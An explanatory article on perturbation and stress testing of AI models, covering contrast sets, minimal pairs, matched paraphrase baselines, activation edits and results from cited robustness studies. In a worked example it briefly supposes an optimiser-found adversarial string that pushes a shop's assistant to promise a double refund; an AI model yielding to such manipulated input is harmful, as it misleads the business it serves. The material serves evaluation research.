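# Naturalistic and synthetic perturbations in stress tests of AI models

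## What a perturbation test is and what counts as natural

A perturbation test compares an AI model's behaviour with and without a deliberate change, called a perturbation, to its input, context or internal activity. Testers use this method to find failures that do not show up in a plain accuracy score and to work out what a behaviour depends on. Interpreting the results is the harder part, because a change can alter more than the tester intended or put the model in a state it would never reach in use.

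### One request, four perturbations

Suppose a shop uses a language model as its customer assistant. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, today is 20 March, and a customer writes: "I bought these headphones on 3 March and the left side has gone dead. Can I send them back?" The right answer is yes.

A tester could change one fact, so that the purchase date reads 3 January, or scramble letters inside the words ("haedphones", "sned them bcak"). The tester could also append a string of word fragments and punctuation found by an optimiser, a search program that tries thousands of candidates and keeps whichever pushes the model hardest towards a particular reply, such as a promise of a double refund. Researchers call the result of such a search an adversarial example. Or the tester could leave the text alone and add a fixed list of numbers to those the network computes while processing the message.

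The new date is an answer-changing edit because it turns the right answer from yes to no, and a model that still says yes has failed. A contrast set is a few small edits of this sort that experts write around an existing test item. The scrambled letters and the appended string are answer-preserving edits: the right answer is still yes, and the model fails if its reply changes. Edits are classified by their effect on the correct answer, so changing "left side" to "right side" is also answer-preserving. It alters a fact, but the customer can still return the headphones. Current test suites mix the two sorts. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) perturbs maths problems in seven ways. Six of them, including paraphrase, typing noise and irrelevant context, keep the answer. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the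 correct response is to refuse.

The distribution of the assistant's inputs is the range of messages it receives and how often each kind appears. Anything outside that range is off-distribution. The January date is well within the range. The optimiser's string is outside it if the test concerns honest customers, but within it if the test concerns a public website where some visitors try to trick the assistant. Whether an input is off-distribution therefore depends on which use the test is about.

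A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token position, typically of several thousand numbers, called an activation. Ordinary text produces only a small part of all possible vectors, and this part is called the activation manifold. An activation outside it is off-manifold.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations for each correct answer. The seven averages lay in order around a loop. A straight line from one day to another leaves the loop and crosses its empty middle. When the researchers moved the activation along such a line, the model's predictions jumped between days that are not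 neighbours. Steering usually means adding a fixed vector, which moves the activation in this kind of straight line.

Off-manifold activations are hard to detect with simple statistics. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, drew artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, then measured how much each vector's length changed over the next layers. At the best layer of each of three models, this measure separated real from artificial activations with a score between 0.965 and 0.997, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The artificial activations also behaved more like real ones as they passed through further layers, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction. If they are right, fluent output after an edit is weak evidence that the edit left the model in a normal state.

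### How a change comes about, and whether it could occur

The words "natural" and "synthetic" conflate two questions about a perturbation, its origin and its occurrence. Origin is whether the change came from a person or the world, or from a rule, an optimiser or an edit to activations. Occurrence is whether the model could encounter the result in the use that the test is about.

In image recognition, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) classifies test sets by the origin of their images. A test set is natural if it contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if somebody altered the images to test robustness. Fog added to a photograph by a program is therefore synthetic, although fog also appears in real photographs. ImageNet-A is natural, although it contains only photographs that one particular network had misclassified,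 and so has a higher share of hard images than any camera would produce. The definition is easy to apply, but it does not show how often a deployed system would see such images.

Work on typing errors tends to count an error as natural if models are likely to meet errors like it in use, even if a program generated it. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) groups algorithm-generated keyboard slips with real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history as "human-like noise", and reserves "synthetic" for punctuation inserted at random. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulates typos from the keyboard layouts of particular languages and treats them as a natural part of what users send.

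In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) measure how much plausibility matters for one kind of edit. They criticize most edits in earlier robustness work as "largely theoretical", meaning that they probe a model without reproducing anything a user does. Their program replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, and as a control they replace a letter with a random one. Across five models, the neighbouring letter lowered accuracy by 3.07 percentage points and the random letter by 3.61. The difference is statistically significant but small, so the implausible edit would have been a fair substitute for the plausible one here, though this may not hold for other edits.

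The opposite mismatch is a fluent sentence that hardly anyone would send. A common test of gender bias gives the model "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and asks whom "he" refers to. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared three tests of this sort with three tasks closer to real use: writing bedtime stories, user personas and exercises for learners of English. Of seven models, the one that was least biased on a short test was also the least biased on a realistic task no more often than expected by chance. The artificial sentences may not fully explain this, since results on the realistic tasks also largely differed from one another. Bias may vary from task to task, and seven models are few for measuring a correlation.

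Edited activations can resemble those that ordinary inputs produce. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a check on three kinds of activation edit in the model Gemma 3. The edited activations pointed in nearly the same direction as the originals, and their lengths were 0.91 to 1.10 times the original, while the lengths of activations on different ordinary inputs differ by factors of 0.90 to 1.11. This is some reassurance, but length and direction are coarse measures. The artificial activations of Finlayson and colleagues matched real ones on richer statistics and were still distinguishable from them.

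A perturbation is naturalistic if it produces something the model could plausibly encounter in the use being tested. It is synthetic if a rule, an optimiser or an edit to activations produced it, whether or not the result could occur in that use. Some perturbations, such as simulated typos, are both.

### Stress tests before the chatbots

Much of this way of thinking predates today's language models. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) observed that one training procedure can yield many models that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. In one example, they built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from the genetic data of a mostly British population, varying only which of several nearly interchangeable genetic markers each predictor used. The predictors did about equally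 well on British test data, but their performance varied far more on people outside that group. A predictor's rank on the British data was only weakly correlated with its rank on the other data (a rank correlation of 0.135).

Ordinary test scores cannot distinguish between such models, so D'Amour and colleagues called for stress tests, which are evaluations on specially designed inputs that can falsify an explicit statement of how the model should behave. They described three kinds of stress test.

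- A stratified evaluation sorts an existing test set by some feature, such as the skin type of the people in the photographs, and compares performance group by group. It alters no input.
- A shifted evaluation replaces the test set with one from a different distribution and compares average performance. The tester may apply a transformation to every item, such as adding noise to images, or may collect new data in a different way.
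- A contrastive evaluation works item by item. From a base input *x* it builds a matched set *T*₁(*x*), *T*₂(*x*) and so on, where each *T* is a transformation, and checks whether the outputs within the set stand in the right relation to each other.

The tests on the headphone request are contrastive. Suppose that in a set of 1,000 answers, scrambling letters makes 20 correct answers wrong and 20 wrong answers correct. A shifted evaluation would show no change in accuracy, but a contrastive one would show 40 changed answers, a flip rate of 4%.

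### What a test can support, and how it misleads

A stress test can support a claim about ordinary use, for example that an assistant mishandles one in fifty misspelt requests. To support such a claim, the tester needs inputs like those customers send, in roughly the same proportions.

A worst-case claim, such as that somebody can get the assistant to promise a double refund, needs much less evidence. One working string proves it, however odd the string looks, as long as an attacker could send it. A search that finds no such string proves less, since a better search might have found one.

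Other claims are about causes, such as that the assistant's reply depends on the purchase date, or that a certain direction in its activations controls whether it agrees. To test these claims, the two runs should differ only in the factor being tested. Whether the input is common matters less, although an off-manifold state could trigger processes that play no part in the model's normal operation. Much confusion comes from citing evidence for one kind of claim in support of another. For example, the optimiser's string proves that a hostile visitor can extract the promise, but it isn't evidence of how often the assistant gives honest customers a wrong answer.

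A spurious finding is an artifact of the test procedure that someone mistakes for a fact about the model in use. It can be a false alarm, a missed failure, or a real effect credited to the wrong cause.

False alarms are common even in careful work. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests on three models. Each test checked only whether the answers to related inputs stood in the expected relation, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. The researchers read more than 900 of the flagged failures by hand and judged 62% of them real. The most common fault in the rest was an edit that had changed too much or too little. For example, one misspelling rule turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, and the test still required the same answer. Randomness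 in the computation can also cause false alarms. When Hu and colleagues gave models the same clean question twice, 7.5% of answers flipped, so a flip rate of 8% under perturbation in that set-up would be almost no evidence that the perturbation had an effect.

A test misses a failure when it passes a model that should have failed. A model that makes the same mistake before and after the edit passes any consistency test. In about 27% of the test groups that Cho and colleagues ran, the answers had the expected relation to each other even though the answer to the original input was wrong. A test can also miss a weakness if the perturbation is too mild. Hu and colleagues found that replacing words with others that sound alike reduced accuracy by almost nothing, and they say this may be because the edit was mild, with at most three swaps per question.

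The dispute over the benchmark GSM-Symbolic shows both a false alarm and a drop blamed on the wrong cause. The benchmark varies the names and numbers in 100 school maths problems to get 50 versions of each. The GSM-Symbolic paper reported that 25 models did worse on the new versions and concluded that they lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models with an analysis that allows for some problems being harder than others, and found a significant change in only 8. The drop is unproven for the other 12, though a test built on 100 base problems could miss a small real effect.

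They also noticed that the new versions contained larger numbers. After they accounted for this, 4 of the 8 remaining cases were no longer statistically significant. The scores of one small model, phi-2, still dropped when the researchers reworded the worked examples in the prompt, but not when the model could write a short program to do the arithmetic. The drop was therefore real, and its likely cause was trouble with larger numbers.

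### The case for each kind of data

The main advantage of natural data is relevance, since the best way to test how the assistant treats customers is with messages from customers. But natural data are scarce, and they reflect the peculiarities of their source. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) presents a collection of over 40,000 real typos from Wikipedia edits. It contains few misspelt proper nouns because such errors are rare in Wikipedia articles, whereas a shop's customers presumably misspell brand names often. Natural data are also confounded. People who send misspelt messages may be in a hurry or writing in a second language, and their messages may also be shorter and vaguer. If the assistant does badly on these messages, the spelling may have little to do with it.

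Vision science has debated natural versus synthetic stimuli for much longer. Victor (2026), in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, explains that experimenters like sine-wave patterns and random noise because their mathematics is explicit and because, if a system is roughly linear, its responses to a set of simple patterns predict its responses to everything else. The method fails deeper in the visual system, where neurons respond to so few images that random noise almost never produces one. Natural images are then a quicker way to find stimuli that these neurons respond to. Yet some of these neurons respond more strongly to unrecognizable computer-generated images than to natural ones, and such images have exposed substantial errors in models of those neurons. Victor thinks the two kinds of stimulus differ less than they appear to.

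Wang, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Develop Data Probes to Fundamentally Understand How Data Affects LLM Performance*, argue for studying language models with sequences drawn from a random process that the researcher has fully specified. The supply is unlimited, the researcher can vary one property at a time, and the confounders of real text are absent. To address the objection that such sequences are too far from real language and leave out culture, context and fact, they propose testing each claim both on the synthetic data and in a matched real setting, with the conditions for rejecting it fixed in advance. A claim that holds only on the synthetic data is a "probe-local result" and does not transfer. Their own example does not meet this standard, because it compares a small model trained on artificial sequences with one trained on real text but judges the real text only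 by eye.

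## Minimal pairs written by people

A person who edits an ordinary message can keep it ordinary and change one thing, which avoids much of the confounding in natural data. A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one respect of interest and as little as possible otherwise. The term comes from linguistics, where it means two words with different meanings that differ in a single sound. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) extended the pair to a set and recommended that every new language dataset include such sets.

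Researchers usually split one pool of items at random into a training set and a test set, so any gaps or habits left by the people who wrote the items appear in both. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs where the second sentence follows, but they often occur in contradictions. A model can learn this pattern and do well on the test set without understanding much. Collecting more items in the same way would reproduce the pattern.

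### Building and scoring a contrast set

The dataset's authors first list the abilities that it should test. They then draw items from the test part, and each of these becomes a pivot. Around each pivot they write one or more small edits, most of which change the correct answer, and label each edited item. While editing they look at no model's output, because otherwise the edits drift towards one model's weaknesses. (An adversarial example is almost the reverse, since it changes the model's answer while the correct answer stays put.)

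Formally, let *d*(*x*, *x*′) be a distance between two inputs and ε a small number. The local decision boundary around a pivot *x* is the set

{(*x*′, *y*′) : *d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε},

where *y*′ is the correct answer to *x*′. A boundary is usually a line or surface between regions, but text has no continuous space to draw one through, so the definition uses labelled points instead. A contrast set *C*(*x*) is any sample from this set, typically chosen so that *y*′ differs from the pivot's own answer *y*. The model passes if it gives the correct answer to every item in *C*(*x*), and contrast consistency is the share of sets that it passes. When Gardner and colleagues report results, the model must also answer the pivot correctly. They never put a number on *d* or ε. An expert's sense of what counts as a small edit does that work.

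The headphone request can serve as a pivot. Suppose a model has learned that the usual limit for returns is 30 days and ignores the number in the shop's policy.

| Change to the request or its context | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (bought 3 March, today 20 March, 30 days allowed) | yes | yes |
| Bought on 3 January | no | no |
| Bought on 20 February | yes | yes |
| Today is 20 April | no | no |
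| 14 days allowed | no | yes |

The model gets four of the five right. If the tester makes the same four kinds of edit to ten such requests, the model gets 40 of 50 answers right (80% accuracy) but passes none of the ten sets, a consistency of 0%. If all ten errors had fallen in two sets, consistency would also have been 80%, and if errors had been scattered at random, it would have been about 33% (0.8⁵). The model would have scored 100% on an ordinary test in which every request came with the 30-day policy. Whether the fault matters to customers depends on whether the shop ever changes its policy.

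Contrast consistency, the share of contrast sets a model passes, is an upper bound on the share of pivots around which the model's boundary matches the true one. A model with a perfect match near a pivot answers every input there correctly, so failing a set proves a mismatch. A model can still pass a set without a perfect match, because experts write only a few of the possible edits, so the share of perfect matches can be much smaller than the share of sets passed. To tighten the bound, Gardner and colleagues take pivots from the ordinary test set and keep contrast sets out of training. The bound holds only if the labels are correct, since a single wrong label makes a perfect model fail its set.

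### Results on ten datasets

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested one model on each, choosing models at or near the best available in 2020. Most were BERT or a relative of it, further trained on the task. These language models are small by present standards. The scores in the first two columns are percentages on each dataset's usual measure, which is not always accuracy.

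| Dataset and task | Original test | Contrast sets | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2: is a sentence about two photographs true? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES: which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English: which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM: does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
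| DROP: questions about quantities in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref: whom or what does an expression refer to? | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES: apply a described effect to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO: common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Every score fell, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. The consistency figures can't be compared across rows, partly because the sets differ in size. BoolQ has nearly five edits per pivot and IMDb has one, and a model is more likely to make at least one error on a larger set.

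The parsing result (UD English) is the most informative. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" attaches to "talks". If the phrase is changed to "with great urgency", it attaches to "demanded". A parser that always chose the same attachment would get one sentence of each pair right and score zero on consistency. If both accuracies in the table cover the same 150 pairs, consistency could range from 10.7% to 46%, and independent errors would put it near 30%. The actual figure, 17.3%, is close to the minimum, so the parser's choice mostly did not depend on the phrase's content. The same type of parser scores 95.7% on a standard collection of parsed sentences. For the film reviews, independent errors would give a consistency of about 79% and the actual figure is 77.8%, so consistency adds little information beyond the two accuracies.

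To check whether the edited items were simply harder, team members answered at least 100 original items and their edited versions in each of four datasets, skipping any they had written themselves. Human scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref. Gardner and colleagues call human performance on the two versions comparable, which is fair for three of the four datasets. On Quoref, the model's score fell by 15.1 points, so greater difficulty may explain nearly half of that drop.

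Labelling the edits by type helps locate a model's faults. On DROP, the model scored 67.5 when the edit added a step of reasoning but only 47.3 when it changed the order of events. In the original data, questions about order usually follow the order of the passage, so a model can rely on an easy rule. Most edits took one to three minutes each, which is 17 to 50 hours for a thousand. Edits for parsing took about 15 minutes each.

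### Training on the edits

The same kind of edit can be used in training data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to revise film reviews and SNLI pairs so that a different label became correct, without unnecessary changes. Adding such revisions to training data is called counterfactual augmentation. Each review then appears twice with opposite labels and mostly the same words, so the shared words no longer predict the label. Classifiers trained on only the originals or only the revisions did badly on the other set, while those trained on both did well on both.

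The benefit was uneven on text from other sources. Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that such training teaches a model to use the features that the editors changed but can keep it from learning equally valid features that they left alone. It can also strengthen misleading correlations already in the data. If every edit to the headphone request changed the purchase date, a model could learn to use dates and ignore the policy. Testing has the same limit, because a model trained on one team's edits may pass that team's contrast sets by having learned how those people edit.

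### When a minimal pair gives a false positive

Gardner and colleagues scored the answers that models gave. Many other tests with minimal pairs supply two finished sentences and count how often the model assigns the correct one a higher probability. For translation, the usual score of a sentence *Y*, given a source sentence *X*, is the average log-probability of its tokens:

score(*Y* | *X*) = (1/|*Y*|) Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *X*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁).

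In these tests, the model must choose between two sentences that it might never have written, whereas users see only the translations it does write. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, checked whether this difference matters by testing two claims about English–German translation systems that they had good reason to think false. One was that the systems constantly use the vague noun *Ding* ("thing"). The other was that they put nouns in the genitive after prepositions that take the dative, a mistake people make when trying to sound correct. Both errors are very rare in the systems' actual translations. For comparison, Vamvas and Sennrich tested two errors that such systems do make, dropping the negative prefix *un-* and leaving out a clause.

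They tested a large model and a smaller one trained to imitate its translations (distillation). On pairs made from human translations, the small model preferred the wrong sentence in 5.3% of the *Ding* pairs and 8.8% of the genitive pairs, compared with 0.9% and 4.6% for the large model. A tester would be wrong to conclude from these figures that both models sometimes write sentences with these errors and that the small one does so more often.

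Vamvas and Sennrich traced the problem to unfamiliar text. They measured how much higher a model scores its own best translation than the sentence it prefers in the pair, and called the average gap the distributional discrepancy. The small model had learned from machine translations, which are more uniform than human ones, and its gap on the *Ding* pairs was 2.5. When they rebuilt the pairs from the output of commercial translation systems, the gap shrank to 0.7, and the small model's wrong choices fell to 1.3% for *Ding* and 0.4% for the genitive. The real errors became rarer but did not vanish, with wrong choices falling from 21.7% to 6.1% on the prefix and from 28.7% to 13.7% on omitted clauses.

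Some of this improvement may come from easier items. Vamvas and Sennrich discarded machine translations that they could not check automatically against the human version, which reduced the genitive test from 3,404 pairs to 635 and probably removed awkward cases. But the *Ding* test stayed about the same size, at over 18,600 pairs, and its false alarms also fell by three quarters.

They set two conditions for inferring a model's general behaviour from minimal pairs. The hypothesis should be well motivated before testing, because a tester who tries many unlikely hypotheses will find apparent support for some of them. The test text should also resemble what the model handles in use, which for a translation system includes its own output. Human-written pairs are still useful for testing how a model handles improbable text, as when a translator types half a sentence and the system has to continue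 it. There is no forced choice when a model simply answers a question, as with most contrast sets, but an expert's phrasing can still differ from a customer's.

### Edits written by programs

Writing edits by hand is slow, so people keep trying to automate it. Gardner and colleagues thought that rules could generate edits that keep the answer, but that generating edits that change it usually requires a system that can already do the task.

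*MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) automated the easier kind. Earlier sets of edited inference problems, including those of Kaushik and colleagues, had lowered scores by 14 to 30%, but many of the edits also changed the sentence structure or the number of words the two sentences share. Either change could make a model fail for reasons unrelated to the inference. MERGE therefore replaces a word that occurs in both sentences of an SNLI pair, for example changing "boy" to "girl" in both. Language models propose the new word, which must belong to the same word class as the old one, be more probable in context and not already appear in the problem.

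The researchers drew 20 variants for each of 2,222 problems and tested 13 older models trained for this task, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. Average accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points. When a model had to get at least 18 of the 20 variants right to earn credit for a problem, scores were 4.3 to 8.6 points below accuracy on the originals. Stricter rules produced drops of up to about 20 points, but those are harder to interpret. In a hand check, 91 of 100 variants were good, so a typical set of 20 contains one or two flawed variants, and requiring a perfect score penalizes models for some of them. Errors in the original labels also affect the results. No model got any variant right for 31 of the problems, and only 29% of those problems had a correct original label.

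In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write new questions and edits for DROP and for CondaQA, a dataset about negation that pairs each question with four versions of a passage. In one version, a fire might destroy everything except a guitar and a car, and in another it might destroy the guitar too. The question is whether the owner could still play the guitar. After the researchers had revised the prompts several times, one of them judged 72.8% of the generated CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the generated DROP questions valid. Sixteen language researchers then compared machine-written and human-written material without knowing which was which. In five of six comparisons, they preferred the machine-written version more often, apparently because it was simpler and followed the guidelines more closely.

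The machine-written version was also easier for models. On DROP, all five models tested were more consistent on it, and GPT-4o rose from 34% to 60%. On CondaQA, three of the five improved. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 51.2% to 36.4%, and from first place to last, and Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests cannot be trusted even to rank models. That conclusion is less secure than the finding about difficulty, because the percentages are consistent with samples of only 43 and 44 bundles (a bundle is a question with its four passages). Llama would have passed 22 bundles in the first sample and 16 in the second.

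Part of the gap in difficulty could come from noise in the human-written items. The sixteen researchers accepted only 58.1% of the original CondaQA questions as valid, while the machine-written items had to pass a validity check before they were used to test models. Noise can't be the main cause, though, because people pass 81.6% of the human-written bundles in CondaQA's development set and the reasoning model o3-mini passes 45.9%. The machine-written versions seem to lack variety. Crowd workers interpreted their instructions loosely and added their own details, and their CondaQA questions were considerably longer.

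### Current models on easy questions

Models have improved greatly since most of these experiments, but the gap between accuracy and consistency remains. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from leading companies on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions come in families of four, each with a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each.

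The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Under the sixteen-answer rule they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. All five top models scored 100% when given credit for at least one success in four tries, so lack of ability doesn't explain their failures. The rule is stricter than contrast consistency, which uses one answer per item, and it combines two sources of failure, difficulty with a particular variant and inconsistent answers to the same question across runs.

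The errors are also spread very unevenly across families. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on single tries. If its errors were independent, it would get all sixteen answers right in about 70% of families, but it did so in 92.4%. A small number of families therefore account for nearly all of its failures.

The 85.8% does not estimate how models do on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues selected for difficulty. They kept a seed question only if at least one of five slightly older models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if such a failure would look absurd to a person. Gardner and colleagues advised against selecting items this way. It is a sensible way to find remaining weaknesses, but it makes the exam harder than a random sample of simple questions. The questions were not trivial for people either. According to Faisal, human raters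 averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the top models' single-try scores and cannot be compared with a score that requires sixteen correct answers.

Errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position, make up 73% of all wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the 544 questions include an image. The 18 models therefore answered text-only questions wrongly at most about half as often as questions with an image, so the overall score probably understates how reliable these models are on text-only tasks.

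## Comparing a targeted edit with a harmless edit of the same size

Even a realistic minimal pair changes both the fact of interest and the wording that carries it. Suppose the shop's assistant replies differently when the headphone request comes from Sarah instead of David. The cause may be the customer's apparent gender, but the reply might also have changed if David had written "has stopped working" instead of "has gone dead". To find out, a tester can make each edit separately and compare their effects. A harmless edit, such as this rewording, is called a matched baseline if it is the same size as the targeted one.

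Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, made this comparison on 919 patient descriptions, or vignettes, from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. They kept only diagnosis questions in which the patient's gender should make no difference. Swapping all gendered words ("he" to "she", "male" to "female") changed 14.9% of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, or about 137 answers. Paraphrasing one randomly chosen sentence changed almost as many, 14.1%, or about 130. Without that second figure, the first would look like serious gender bias.

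The difference of seven answers is not statistically significant (p = 0.27), though gender may still play some part. The p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a gender effect of up to about 3 points on top of the effect of rewording. A 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a significant difference (p = 0.04). The two results agree reasonably well, since the gender swap could add one or two points to the effect of rewording in both models. The baseline does rule out that nearly 15% of the smaller model's diagnoses depend on gender. A model that changes 14% of its diagnoses when a sentence is reworded has a serious fault, but removing gender bias would not fix this general instability.

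### One treatment, several versions

Yang and colleagues explain the problem in terms of causal inference. An experiment estimates the effect of a treatment by comparing outcomes with and without it. The estimate has a clear meaning only if all versions of the treatment have the same effect, an assumption called treatment variation irrelevance. For example, a trial of "exercise" does not measure a single effect if some participants swim and others lift weights.

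A language model receives a patient's gender only through words, such as pronouns, an entry on a form, a first name or a mention of her husband. Each option also changes other properties of the text, such as how common its phrases are and how it splits into tokens. An edit to the patient's gender is therefore a compound treatment that changes both gender and wording, and "the effect of gender on the diagnosis" is ill-defined until somebody specifies the wording.

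The literature on causal inference offers several ways to deal with this. A researcher can narrow the treatment until its versions no longer differ in effect, or try many versions and show that the effect is stable. Yang and colleagues instead look for a meaningful average effect across versions, asking whether the targeted edits change the output more, on average, than edits that change only the wording. The result applies to the particular edits in the test, and another way of expressing gender might give a different answer.

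### How the comparison works

Yang and colleagues first measure the targeted edit by counting the token insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the original text into the edited one, then dividing by the number of tokens in the original. They then ask GPT-5.2 to paraphrase the original and tell it after each attempt how much of the text it has changed. It has up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the targeted edit's size. If it fails, they normally keep the closest attempt that does not exceed that size. In one message, a 28-year-old woman reports "a somewhat intense ache" after sneezing. The gender swap changes one of the message's 58 tokens, and so does the paraphrase, which replaces "somewhat" with "fairly".

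Size matters because models react more to larger edits. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 medical texts to different degrees, the flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B on one question rose from 6% with 5% of tokens changed to 14% with 60% changed. A baseline that is too small makes the targeted edit look important, and one that is too large can hide a real effect. (Experiments that edit activations need a similar control, such as an unrelated vector of the same length.)

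The next step is to measure how far each edit moves the output. Let *p*ᵢ be the original text of item *i*, *p*ᵢ′ the targeted edit and *p*ᵢ″ the paraphrase. The simplest measure is the flip rate,

FR = (1/*N*) Σᵢ **1**[*a*(*p*ᵢ) ≠ *a*(*p*ᵢ′)],

where *a*(*p*) is the model's answer and **1**[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The flip rate misses any shift that does not cross the decision boundary, the point at which the model switches from one answer to another. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer is still yes and the flip rate is zero, although the probability of "no" has tripled.

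Jensen-Shannon divergence registers such shifts because it compares the probabilities themselves. If *P* and *Q* are the model's probabilities for the possible answers before and after the edit, and *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*) is their average, then

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), with KL(*P* ‖ *M*) = Σₖ *P*(*k*) log [*P*(*k*)/*M*(*k*)].

With logarithms to base 2, JSD runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The fall from 0.95 to 0.85 gives a JSD of about 0.02. For each item, the tester subtracts the divergence caused by the paraphrase from the divergence caused by the targeted edit, then uses a one-sided paired t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. Pairing helps because the model's output on some borderline vignettes changes under almost any edit. The flip rate is a single number for the whole dataset, so the tester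 instead resamples the items many times and counts how often the targeted edit fails to produce more flips than the paraphrase.

Both measures ignore direction. To test whether a model leans a particular way, Yang and colleagues use a signed regression on the log-odds *y*, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. Let *d*ᵢ be +1 if the edit makes the person female and −1 if it makes the person male. Then

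Δᵢ = β *d*ᵢ + εᵢ, where Δᵢ = *y*(*p*ᵢ′) − *y*(*p*ᵢ″).

The least-squares estimate of β is the average of *d*ᵢΔᵢ. Random shifts mostly cancel in this average, but even a small consistent shift remains.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on two cases where the right result is fairly obvious. As a positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" Llama 3.1 8B changed 87% of its answers and the 70B version 96%, compared with about 3% and 0% after a paraphrase. As a negative control, they made the patient one year older and asked the same question. On four of five measures, the effect on the 8B model was not significantly larger than that of the paraphrase. The fifth result was just under the usual significance threshold (p = 0.046), which is unremarkable among five tests.

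The positive control is so strong that almost any method would detect it. The evidence for moderate effects comes from simulations in which Yang and colleagues added random shifts of known size to the models' real outputs. JSD detected moderate shifts reliably in conditions where the flip rate did little better than chance. When there was no true effect, the tests gave a false positive 4.3% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%.

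### Gender and style in medical advice

The main reanalysis uses MedPerturb, a dataset for testing whether details without clinical content affect models and clinicians in the same way. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had a language model edit patient descriptions in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing gender markers, adding hedges such as "maybe", and adding exclamations and intensifiers, a style they call "colourful". Four models and 36 medical students then judged whether each patient should manage at home, come in for a visit, or receive resources such as a lab test.

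To measure stability, Gourabathina and colleagues used the mutual information between answers before and after an edit,

MI = Σ *P*(*a*, *b*) log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))],

where *a* is the answer to the original, *b* is the answer to the edited version and the sum runs over all combinations of yes and no. The students scored higher than the models on nearly every comparison. Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that gender and style influence models more than people, possibly because the models rely on these cues. People were not steadier in every respect. When GPT-4 turned a case into a doctor-patient conversation or a summary, the students changed their recommendations more than the models did.

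A side experiment in the same paper suggested that the models were sensitive to changes of all kinds. Asking the three questions together instead of separately changed 11% to 21% of answers, depending on the model and question.

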